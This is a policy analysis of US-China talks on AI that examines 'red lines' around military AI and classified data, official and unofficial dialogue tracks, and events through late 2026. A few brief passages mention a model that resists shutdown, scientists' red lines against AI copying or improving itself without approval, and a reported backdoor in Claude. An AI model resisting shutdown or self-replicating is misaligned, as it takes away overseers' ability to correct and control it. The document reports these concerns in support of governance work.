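# Red Lines and Minimum Stability in US-China Talks on AI: Protecting Military Systems and Classified Data

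## The proposal and the ideas behind it

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and they compete over it in trade, science and weapons. Their governments held their first official talks on AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024, let the talks lapse, and agreed two years later to resume them. Some scholars and officials think the talks would go better if the two sides first agreed on which AI matters to exclude from cooperation, above all military systems and classified data, and then worked together on the rest. Proponents of this approach often call these limits "red lines".

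Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has stated the idea most clearly. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) asked both governments to define the "sensitive areas where cooperation is infeasible" and to avoid continually expanding them. They could then cooperate in less sensitive areas, she wrote, such as AI safety principles, best practices and capacity-building. She added that official channels should stay open even in a crisis.

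The closed areas have a practical purpose. A refusal to discuss a system can currently look like concealment or a snub. If both governments agree beforehand to keep that system off the agenda, a refusal gives neither of them reason for suspicion or offense, and officials can spend the meeting on something else. The promise not to enlarge the closed areas matters just as much, since either government could otherwise declare any awkward subject a matter of national security.

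Xiao does not name the areas, or say who would draw the boundary or what should happen if one government moves it. The step is one of four she offers, and it comes after an appeal to stop treating AI as a zero-sum struggle and before proposals for joint work on safety and on helping developing countries.

### The security dilemma

Her argument rests on the security dilemma, an old idea in international relations that the political scientist John Herz named in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). In Herz's account, groups that live side by side with no authority above them have reason to fear that others will attack or dominate them, so each gathers power to be safe. Each group's added power makes its neighbours less safe. They cannot be sure what it is for, so they prepare for the worst and gather power of their own. The group that moved first then has more to fear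 than when it started, even if nobody wants a war.

War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* includes an organiser's account of a US military-funded crisis simulation from the 2010s that followed the same pattern. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from a maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, expecting this to reassure Beijing. The Chinese team was alarmed, because the carrier was now better placed to launch strikes and harder to hit. One exercise is weak evidence of how governments behave, but it does show that one side's good intentions are not enough to reassure the other.

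Xiao takes four elements from Herz and looks for each in AI. The first, a missing authority, is easy to find because no binding international treaty governs the technology. For the second, mutual suspicion, she cites Washington's reaction to Chinese industrial plans such as "Made in China 2025", and the American export controls and investment screening that followed, which Beijing sees as an effort to hold China back. The third and fourth, competitive self-protection and a loss of security for all sides, have weaker support. She cites the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East and surveys in which people in many countries report feeling insecure, but neither shows that rivalry over AI caused the insecurity. Most of the threatening steps she describes are American. An American author would probably have started elsewhere, perhaps with the 2026 White House memorandum that accused mainly China-based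 actors of copying the abilities of US models on an industrial scale.

Advanced chips are a better example than any Xiao gives. Washington restricts their sale to protect its lead. Beijing concludes that it cannot safely rely on foreign supply, and China's own chip industry grows. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) puts the Chinese share of AI accelerator shipments within China at more than 41 percent in 2025. As China needs American chips less, Washington loses leverage over it, and those who already favoured tighter controls see a stronger case for them. Xiao's own examples were more balanced by September 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) cites US restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters alongside a Chinese government database's report of a "backdoor"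 in Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. After that report, the Chinese firm Alibaba barred its staff from using Claude.

AI may be an especially bad case of the dilemma. Robert Jervis, who developed Herz's idea in the 1970s, argued that the dilemma is most severe when nobody can tell offensive from defensive preparations and the attacker has the advantage. Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, described a related difficulty, which he calls a double problem, in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, the paper to which Xiao was also responding. The same software can run on civilian and military networks, and even among military machines an observer can hardly tell a drone that runs AI from one that does not. Inspections would settle the matter, but they would also expose weaknesses and invite spying. Another difficulty,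 which Xiao points out in *Beyond the AI Race*, is that when the two sides distrust each other, one may mistake the other's malfunction for an attack, and fast systems leave little time to find out which it was.

Sebastian Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably drives them to compete. If he is right, Xiao's hope that both sides can "break free" is misplaced. Her own position has moved somewhat closer to his. In 2025 she called rebuilding basic mutual trust "the only viable path forward". A few months later, in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) judged strategic trust over AI unrealistic under present conditions and asked only for limited cooperation to make miscalculation less likely. She also observed that Western governments tend to see trust as a product of rules and transparency,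 while Chinese diplomacy more often treats it as a precondition.

The red-line proposal fits this narrower aim better than it fits the original one. Each government only needs to know what it will not discuss, and can mark those subjects as closed without assuming anything about the other's intentions. Even rivals who expect to compete indefinitely can both be harmed by an accident.

### Two meanings of "red line"

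Xiao uses "red line" to mean a boundary around a subject. For example, if the two governments agreed not to ask or tell each other how they design their weapons, weapon design would be a closed area.

Sun Chenghao, her colleague at Tsinghua, used the same words in the same joint publication, but to mean categories of military AI that should be "strictly off limits", much like a taboo. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, gives the example of November 2024, when Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In Sun's view, this drew a "clear red line". It prohibits handing the decision to a machine but leaves the two governments free to discuss the subject.

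Most writing about AI safety follows Sun's usage. *Topics for Track IIs*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), proposes consensus on red lines for AI development and deployment "that should not be crossed". The analyst Paul Triolo wants the two governments to define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and the theft of models, but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers this too ambitious for the next round of talks. Diplomats use the term in a third way, for a threat that one side issues alone. Semafor's *View: The US and China’s delicate, new equilibrium*, for example, describes Beijing as warning Washington not to cross its red lines, of which Taiwan is the main one. Such a limit may be serious, but it is not one that both sides recognise.

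"Red line" can mean either a prohibited act or an area closed to discussion or cooperation, and confusing the two can spoil a meeting. Suppose an American official proposes "a red line on NC3", meaning nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of attack, advise leaders and carry their orders. She has a prohibited act in mind, so she wants to discuss in detail which functions a machine may perform and what counts as a human decision. Her Chinese counterpart thinks she wants to close the subject to discussion, and agrees. Both report success, and at the next meeting each accuses the other of breaking the agreement. Conversely, a Chinese scholar who calls military AI a red line, meaning that the two armies will not work on it together, may seem to an American listener to be demanding a ban on military AI, which neither government would accept. Even within NC3, Sun regards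 a complete ban on AI as unrealistic.

The two kinds of limit are also broken in different ways. Someone oversteps a closed area by asking, offering or prying, and the usual remedy is to change the subject. A government breaks a prohibition by acting, which gives the other side a grievance that may be military.

Prohibited acts and closed areas can both apply to one field. Xiao cites the nuclear understanding in the passage where she proposes closed areas, as evidence that national security concerns need not prevent agreement on matters of survival. Two governments can promise that no machine will decide on a nuclear launch and still not describe their launch systems, though neither can then easily check that the other is complying. In September 2026 Xiao also suggested voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. These lists cover prohibited acts, and drafters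 could reasonably borrow the name because it is hard to confuse with closed areas.

### Baseline stability, bottom lines and the official formula

Such an understanding might at least secure baseline stability, in which the rivalry continues but accidents and misreadings do not become crises and the two sides keep talking. "Baseline stability" is a working label that neither government uses as an official term.

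Its absence was clear in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon drifted over North America, the US military shot it down, and relations suffered badly over what Beijing called "an entirely unexpected accident". Clifford Kupchan, chairman of the risk consultancy Eurasia Group, recalled the affair at a Beijing forum in July 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Why US and China are struggling to reach a consensus* (2026). He advised the leaders to decide which matters are too important to put at risk and to keep them separate from the rest of the relationship, as Washington and Moscow did with arms control. This would protect cooperation from the rivalry, whereas Xiao's fence keeps the most sensitive parts of the rivalry out of the cooperation. An understanding could well use both.

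The official description closest to baseline stability comes from a senior American official who helped plan the May 2026 summit. According to the Atlantic Council's *The myth of US-China stability*, the official described stability as a low but durable floor under the relationship. The article argues that the two governments want calm for opposite purposes, Washington to rebuild its leverage and Beijing to consolidate its gains. Baseline stability is compatible with both aims because it does not limit what either side builds in the meantime.

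Strategists usually want more than baseline stability. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, a Chinese study of how American military AI affects strategic stability, divide the concept into crisis stability, in which neither side feels pressed to strike first or to escalate, and arms-race stability, in which neither feels driven into a build-up. Baseline stability covers much of the first and almost none of the second. They argue that American military AI damages both, and they recommend that China strengthen its own AI-enabled forces while it promotes international rules. Strengthening those forces fits the security dilemma that Herz described, in which one state's efforts to protect itself lead others to arm.

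Chinese texts also use the term "bottom line" (*dixian*), which translators sometimes turn into "baseline". The terms overlap, but baseline stability describes the state of a relationship, while a bottom line is a minimum below which a party will not let things fall. The chair's statement at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 used "bottom line" for a minimum of AI safety, while the researchers at Fudan University wrote of a shared understanding "on bottom lines" between the two leaders. The term can mean a safety standard, one government's final position, or a limit that both accept. An interpreter who hears it would do well to ask what the minimum applies to and whether the other side has accepted it.

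The official formula is broader than any of these. At the Beijing summit on 14 May 2026, Xi announced that he and President Donald Trump had agreed on a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability". According to CNA's *‘Constructive strategic stability’*, Xi gave it four parts: cooperation as the mainstay, measured competition, manageable differences, and lasting stability in which peace can be expected. He meant it to guide relations for three years and beyond. Neither the White House account of that day's talks nor Trump's remarks at the banquet that evening mentioned the phrase. Li Yaqi, a researcher in Singapore, told CNA that the side that names the relationship sets its terms.

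Washington has since moved closer to the wording. In September the leaders adopted a longer version that bases the relationship on respect, fairness and reciprocity, though Berliner Zeitung's *Trumps strategischer Kurswechsel* (2026) concedes that many analysts in Washington consider it empty. Sun Yun of the Stimson Center, an American think tank, said in July that the leaders had agreed on the phrase but not on its meaning. She told the same forum as Kupchan that Beijing stresses cooperation, while Washington wants to manage disputes and, above all, establish regular contact between the two militaries. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University warned there that strategic stability would end if the United States resumed arms sales to Taiwan.

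On that reading, the formula includes conditions unrelated to AI. Baseline stability has to hold during a dispute over Taiwan, because an accident would be most dangerous then. Drafters of an AI understanding can cite the formula for political cover and still write the operative text to the narrower standard.

### Military AI and classified data

Military AI is software that learns from data or imitates judgement and that armed forces build into their equipment and staff work. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes models built into sensors, data systems and command systems. Armed forces can use them to watch an adversary, process the data they collect, and deliver conventional, cyber or nuclear weapons. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) lists kinds already in service, including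 uncrewed aircraft, surface vessels and submarines, and platforms that help commanders choose targets. Both nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems and supply depots can contain such software, so it is hard to judge a system's danger from the label alone.

Classified data is information that a government has formally marked as secret because its disclosure would harm national security. Only authorised people may see it. In AI, it can include intelligence images used to train a model, recorded signatures of ships and missiles, or test results that show where a system fails. It can also include work on safety. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that a US executive order of June 2026 began building a classified process for evaluating AI models, with a focus on cyber risks. If the findings stay secret, American officials may be unable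 to share the results that would be most useful in a dialogue on safety.

Military AI and classified data are the usual candidates for protection, for somewhat different reasons. The fear with military AI is that an adversary who learns how a targeting system fails also learns how to fool it. Sun adds that the two governments lack both the trust and the means of verification that openness about nuclear and other strategic forces would need. Sharing classified data raises a legal obstacle before a strategic one, since an official who disclosed it without authority could be prosecuted at home. Classified data is also harder to define in negotiations. Negotiators can describe the limits of military AI as a subject, but either government can classify almost any document, so if one side excludes "whatever is classified" from the talks, the other cannot see how much that covers.

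However, excluding military AI entirely would seriously weaken the talks, because some of the accidents they are meant to contain would happen there. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, argues for discussing it because the two sides could agree on measures against accidents without unrealistic constraints on military innovation. Not all Chinese scholars oppose this. A commentary on the website China-US Focus treats military AI as both a field of competition and a source of shared risks. The Tsinghua researchers whose work appears in CSIS's *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue* saw some agreement on basic principles in defence, though they expected more from subjects such as crime and terrorism.

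Kahl suggests that the two militaries exchange their principles for testing AI and documenting their processes, "not code", and notify each other of exercises that involve drone swarms. This would let them discuss the parts of a system's behaviour that could start a fight while keeping its design secret.

### The three tracks

Diplomats sort talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, such as the 2024 Geneva meeting. In Track 1.5 talks, officials attending in a private capacity meet with outside experts. Track 2 talks are unofficial and involve scholars, former officials, retired officers and company experts.

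Xiao's proposal came out of a Track 2 dialogue that Brookings and her centre at Tsinghua have run since October 2019. The dialogue had met 14 times by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Chinese collection on AI development and governance in the two countries. Each team wrote its own glossary of AI terms because, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, each side needed to know precisely what the other meant.

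### Where things stand in December 2026

In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence" or SI. The channel was not yet working in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Washington also tightened its chip controls in November, and the two presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. The outcomes announced so far concern communication and human control,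 and none puts any area off limits.

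## Choosing between official and unofficial talks

Talks on closed areas or prohibited acts can be official or unofficial, and the choice limits what they can produce. Officials can commit their governments but speak from instructions, while scholars and engineers can explore ideas freely but can't commit anyone. So far the United States and China have relied far more on unofficial talks between experts. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had met 14 times before the two governments held their second meeting on AI.

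### What each track can do

In Track 1 talks the delegates are serving officials, usually from several ministries, who arrive with positions their ministries have already agreed on. Their words therefore carry weight, and they speak carefully. If an American official wonders aloud whether the talks might leave out satellite imagery, her Chinese counterparts will probably report the remark to Beijing as an offer. Delegates usually cannot accept a good idea on the spot, because their ministries must agree first. Agreements reached in these talks are normally political commitments, not treaties. Neither government could take the other to court over any of the AI understandings reached since 2023, though a government that broke one would find the next negotiation harder.

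Track 1.5 talks loosen these constraints a little. One such dialogue, which began in 2023, met for the third time in Beijing on 25 August 2026. According to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), people from Chinese government agencies, local authorities and think tanks met an American group that included the Asia Society. An official in such talks can explain how her ministry sees a problem and take a proposal home without committing the ministry. Her private capacity is partly a formality, because she still has to answer to her superiors. The Beijing agenda also ranged from political trust to trade to technology, which leaves little time for any one question about AI.

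Track 2 suits questions that need hours of patient work, since official delegations would be unlikely to spend a weekend on them. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue held its 13th round over a weekend in Dubai in November 2025, with more than 30 participants, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), an account from CISS, Xiao's centre at Tsinghua. The participants discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers, worked through scenarios, and compared what each side means by "loss of control", which can cover anything from a drone that stops obeying its operator to a model that resists being shut down.

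The weakness of Track 2 is that each side can misjudge whom the other speaks for. Because Tsinghua is a state university, an American may mistake a professor's opinion for a government signal. A Chinese participant could just as easily make this mistake about Colin Kahl, who spoke for the American side in Dubai. He served in the Biden administration, and his views are no guide to what the Trump administration will accept.

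Findings from expert meetings can reach officials in several ways. Participants brief their governments, and Chinese scholars write internal reports for officials, a long-established practice called *neican* ("internal reference"). People also move between think tanks and government jobs. Sometimes a senior official meets the visitors directly. On 23 October 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi met John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board, and the columnist Thomas Friedman. The two Americans told him that malicious use of AI was the greatest risk to stability between the countries, according to UDN's *大陸外長王毅：中美有責任共同發展、管控AI* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Wang replied that the two powers should cooperate as well as guard against risks, and should discuss rules and standards that could apply worldwide.

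A conversation at that level can get a government to act, but it covers only the main points. Staff have to pass on the technical detail, and someone in each government must have the job of receiving it. For most of the time since 2024, it was unclear who that was.

### The official record

Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, but the first took another six months to arrange. It was held in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. The Geopolitechs newsletter article *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the meeting to setting the table for later talks. The White House said the American side raised its concern about misuse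 of AI, including by China, while Beijing said the Chinese side protested against American restrictions on its AI industry.

According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted relief from export controls. This account is slightly oversimplified, since the Chinese delegation also included people from ministries that deal with science and industry. A Chinese official might add that export controls were the AI problem that mattered most to China and that the United States had declined to discuss them.

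When Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, visited Beijing in August 2024, the two governments agreed to hold a second round of talks, but they never did. The only result from this period was the understanding on human control of nuclear weapons that the presidents themselves reached in November 2024. Biden left office two months later, and there were no official talks until Trump went to Beijing in May 2026.

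Bessent was the first to say that the talks would resume. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, he counted planned discussions on "AI protocols" among the trip's three most important achievements. Beijing confirmed the plan on 19 May, four days after Trump's visit ended. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, announced that the presidents had agreed to "hold dialogue between the two governments".

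Arranging the meeting took the whole summer. In July the Americans knew that Bessent would lead their side, but China expected to take another month to decide which ministries would send officials, according to Quartz (2026), which drew on Reuters. On 7 September China's foreign ministry still confirmed only that the two sides were in communication about AI (Shao and Feng, 2026, *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*, Xinhua).

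The renewed dialogue took place in New York on 19 and 20 September, as part of the regular trade talks. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it. *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, describes eight hours of closed-door talks at JPMorgan's headquarters, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer also present. How much of that time went to AI is not public. According to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026), China's commerce ministry announced on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultation mechanism, during its eighth round.

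The word "first" is odd after the 2024 Geneva talks and makes sense only if the count restarts with the trade mechanism. Delegates should therefore not assume that anything the foreign ministry's team said in 2024 binds the people now in charge, or that these people have read the notes from Geneva.

Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days, and the White House published the results late on Friday 25 September. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the governments would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for AI incidents. Beijing published its own list of eight outcomes the next day. The summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts told CBS News (*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) that the working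 groups it set up were valuable because they could keep disputes from escalating.

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about the differences between the countries. The dialogue he described is close to baseline stability.

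### The exchange due by November

It is unclear whether the dialogue met by its deadline. Some accounts in September placed the next meeting in Shenzhen, and Bessent presented the presidents' meeting there on 19 November as a chance to advance the dialogue. AI came up during the hour-long summit, but that conversation was not the exchange on testing methods that Bessent had described. Five days later, the caption to Gilad Abiri's commentary in Caixin (2026), a Chinese business publication, still listed the dialogue as planned for November, which suggests that the Shenzhen summit did not count as the dialogue.

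Only UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives a specific date. It reports that the two sides had confirmed a meeting for 27 November and that their teams had already discussed the agenda and participants, partly in person and partly online. As of early December, neither government appears to have announced that the meeting took place or explained a postponement. Diplomats sometimes meet without publicity, but anyone preparing the next round should treat the November meeting as unconfirmed and ask both sides whether it took place, because the answer determines whether the next meeting needs a new agenda or can continue from the last one.

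The leaders' calendar is firmer. Trump and Xi expect to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, for the fourth time in 2026, though neither side seems to have published an AI agenda for the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for their "constructive" relationship. That plan would be a good place to set a date, a lead agency and a reporting duty for the AI dialogue. Trade may crowd out AI, since the tariff truce between the two countries ends on 10 January 2027. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told The Straits Times in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that Chinese officials need to "negotiate night and day" before Miami to stop further export controls.

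### American and Chinese accounts compared

The two governments have usually agreed that something happened but disagreed about what it was. In May, Bessent spoke of protocols, which implies procedures both sides would follow, while Guo spoke of dialogue, development and the common welfare of the international community. Bessent's remarks alone would have led a reader to expect rules by the autumn, but the outcome was closer to the meetings that Guo's remarks suggested.

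The American and Chinese texts from September are much closer. The White House promised exchanges on "risks and benefits related to SI", and the Chinese wording, as Caixin reported it, differs only in the name of the technology. The White House also said that the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". Chinese statements since then have kept the ordinary term, *rengong zhineng*, which means artificial intelligence. The difference is harmless while both sides know that SI means all AI. In a written rule, however, a Chinese lawyer might later argue that a limit on "super intelligence" covers only systems beyond human ability, so the two language versions need a shared definition at the top.

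The presidents differed more than their staffs did. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China took the same position. A few hours later, beside him at the White House, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). The statements are compatible if Trump meant new regulation at home and Xi meant cooperation between states. But they show the problem a negotiator faces, because Bessent was building a channel that week while his president was telling the public that nothing should change.

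On 28 September Guo again put the dialogue in a wider context, calling it part of building the "constructive" US-China relationship and, in the same answer, asking for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI (Xinhua's Japanese service, 2026). On 22 September Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control the technology. A bilateral dialogue suits both governments for now, because Beijing can present it as a step towards global rules and Washington can present it as a substitute for them.

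The accounts given after Shenzhen also differ. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that, in the Chinese readout, Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain "always" under human control. He did not mention weapons there. The Chinese side has therefore put a general principle in writing, but the promise about military decisions still rests on Bessent's word. An official who wants to rely on that promise should get it into the action plan, in both languages, before asking how anyone would carry it out.

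### The unofficial record

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is the longest-running expert channel on AI and security. It may be most useful because it kept meeting, under three presidencies and through the two years after Geneva, while the official track met only once between 2019 and the summer of 2026. Its glossaries of AI terms can survive a change of government, because an official can use one without having known the people who wrote it.

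Experts from the two countries also met in Thailand in May 2024, the same month as the official talks in Geneva. They could have contributed to those talks or discussed the results, but the timing alone does not show that they did either.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety draw on a different community, mainly senior computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. The dialogues focus on AI that escapes human control and deal little with military matters. The first took place at Ditchley Park in England in October 2023, and others followed in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. At the Beijing meeting the scientists signed a list of red lines, meaning prohibited acts. These include AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval, and AI systems helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

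The two efforts complement each other because the security scholars know how governments negotiate and the scientists know what models can do, but neither group can instruct a ministry or a laboratory. The scientists' list is specific enough for an official text, but someone still has to decide which agency would detect a breach and what would happen next.

### Did the experts prepare the official results?

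Supporters of unofficial talks often credit them with preparing official agreements. One way to test that claim is to ask when an idea first appeared and whether officials already had it from somewhere else.

The nuclear understanding of November 2024 is the most prominent example of what unofficial talks might achieve, but it is hard to credit to them. Washington had adopted the principle as its own policy in 2022, together with Britain and France, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The idea therefore reached Beijing through official channels. *China-US launch AI dialogue* traces a later agreement to the Geneva talks, which were also official. Unofficial discussion may have persuaded Chinese officials that they would give up little by making the pledge. That is plausible but hard to prove, because the people who could confirm it do not publish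 their reasons.

Shared vocabulary is also weak evidence. Roytburg noticed that Xi's line about human control closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. But Beijing had used nearly the same words in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the month in which the scientists first met at Ditchley Park. The government may have influenced the experts, or both may have used a phrase that was already common.

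The dates also count against the idea that the incident channel came from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He called for a global alert system at the Security Council on 23 September, but Bessent had been pressing for a US-China channel the weekend before. Huxiu suggests that the cause was a CNN story of 18 September. CNN reported that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship in the spring because an AI-written report said it was carrying nuclear parts to Iran, until a senior analyst rejected the report. The talks began within two days of the broadcast. Neither government has connected the two events, and planning for the September talks had begun by July, so the story can at most have made them more urgent.

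The best case for expert influence comes from advice that Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander published with Brookings in July 2026. They advised the governments to hold a modest exchange of technical best practices, avoid anything like an arms-control negotiation, and keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models out of the talks. Bessent's plan in November was an exchange of best practices on testing, and Greer had said before the September talks that chip controls were not on the agenda, according to Huxiu. The official approach closely matched the earlier advice, but it was also the obvious thing to try after Geneva, so officials may have arrived at it on their own.

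On this evidence, unofficial (Track 2) talks have supplied wording, options and personal contacts, which officials have used when they already wanted a result. There is little sign that experts talked either government into something it did not want. Planners can expect Track 2 to help with drafting, but not to replace a political decision.

The Carnegie Endowment thinks doubt about the official talks is warranted, and it would reject any deal that loosens chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. The objection to such a deal is sound, because delivered chips cannot be recalled and safety promises are hard to check. It has less force against an exchange of test methods, where each side offers information it has chosen to share. Carnegie's account of Geneva also points to a problem that planning can correct. If two delegations expect different conversations, their talks will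 fail whatever their governments intend.

Another doubt is whether a few glossaries justify fourteen rounds of unofficial talks in under seven years. The talks cost very little, though, compared with the damage a misread exercise at sea could do. The more serious danger is that governments point to frequent expert meetings as proof that they are managing AI risk. Between May 2024 and September 2026, they would have had little other evidence to offer.

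### Choices that decide whether a meeting works

#### Which ministry leads

The lead agency shapes the talks from the start. In 2024 the foreign ministry led for China and handled AI as one issue within a difficult relationship. In 2026 the work moved to the trade negotiators. The foreign ministry had announced the dialogue in May. But when a reporter asked on 8 October when the new body would first meet, the ministry's spokeswoman suggested asking the "competent department", according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn (2026). Her reply implied that another agency was responsible but did not identify it.

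The trade channel meets often, and Bessent and He can reach their presidents quickly. But using it makes AI one more item in a negotiation about tariffs and minerals. By Roytburg's account, looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, so a Chinese negotiator has a strong reason to raise them in the same talks. If the tariff truce collapses in January, the AI dialogue may end too.

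A technical agency would lead a better discussion of testing. But the US government's centre for evaluating AI models belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the chip controls, so Chinese counterparts may doubt that its testers have come only to discuss tests. In China, several bodies share responsibility for AI, which may be why choosing the participants took so long.

Military questions need separate talks, because Treasury cannot commit the Pentagon and trade officials in Beijing cannot commit the People's Liberation Army. The two militaries already have working channels. *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and that naval officers from both countries met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters.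 It also reports slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which it attributes to differing views within the American administration. A question about AI-guided drones near a warship belongs with the naval officers, who know what a warship's crew does in the first minute.

#### Expertise and authority

The people who understand AI systems are seldom the ones who can commit a government. In Geneva, the American delegation had strong expertise, but neither delegation was senior enough to promise much. In New York, the negotiators had more authority, but Bessent made his career in finance and He Lifeng in economic planning, and neither background prepares someone to judge whether a proposed test would catch a dangerous model.

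Brookings recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts. This works only if the experts meet first, for long enough to find out where they disagree, and then write down two or three options in terms a minister can accept or refuse. If both groups sit down together at the start, the experts usually stay silent because nobody wants to correct a minister in front of the other side. The minister should also name one official to stay responsible for the issue between meetings. Without that official, the experts have nobody to report to, as was the case throughout the period after Geneva.

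Unofficial talks can narrow the gap with few resources. A government that lacks suitable experts can ask a Track 2 group for a short paper on a defined question, such as which kinds of model failure both countries already test for. It can then send an official to listen to the group's discussion of the paper. The experts remain free to disagree, and the official learns the material without having to negotiate it.

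#### Who is afraid to travel

Some of the best-informed people will not travel to the talks. Chinese scientists have been questioned or refused entry at American airports. According to press reports in early 2025, Chinese officials advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States, partly because they feared the travelers would be detained and partly because they feared they would give away secrets. Americans worry about exit bans, which Chinese authorities can use to stop foreigners from leaving the country. Company engineers have another reason to stay home, because their employers see legal risk in any conversation with a competitor from the other country.

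The effect on a meeting is easy to miss because policy scholars, who are used to such trips and have less to lose, still fill the seats. Organisers can hold meetings in third countries, as the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue did in Dubai and other experts did in Thailand, although the published account of the Dubai round gives no reason for the choice. They can also ask both governments for written assurance that participants may enter and leave freely. An official invitation helps Chinese researchers in particular, because it allows their institutions to approve their participation. These measures do not settle what participants may safely tell each other.

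#### Measures announced just before a meeting

Washington has repeatedly announced measures against China within days of talking to it. On the day of the Geneva talks, the Biden administration raised tariffs on Chinese electric vehicles, semiconductors and other goods. On 8 September 2026, less than two weeks before the New York meeting, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying US models. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips. On 25 November, two days before the reported date of the AI dialogue, Washington announced plans for a 20 percent tariff on China, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

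In the first three cases, Beijing protested, and in November it threatened countermeasures, but it still attended the talks. This suggests that the Chinese leadership keeps chip disputes separate from AI talks when it wants the talks. In the fourth case, nobody outside the two governments seems to know whether the meeting took place, and if it did not, the tariff is only one possible reason. Disputes over Taiwan are a greater threat to dialogue. In July 2024, Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington because of American arms sales to the island.

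Even when a meeting goes ahead after a new control is imposed, the Chinese delegation has to spend its opening statement on the grievance, and its technical members can look naive at home if they then share anything useful. Neither side will promise to stop imposing controls for the sake of a dialogue, but each could promise that its lead negotiator will know about new controls in advance and tell the other side before the press does. Bessent was in a position to do this in November because his department had helped draft the chip rules, according to The Straits Times.

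### Matching questions to tracks

Most subjects need more than one track, in sequence. The table gives the place to start and the place to finish.

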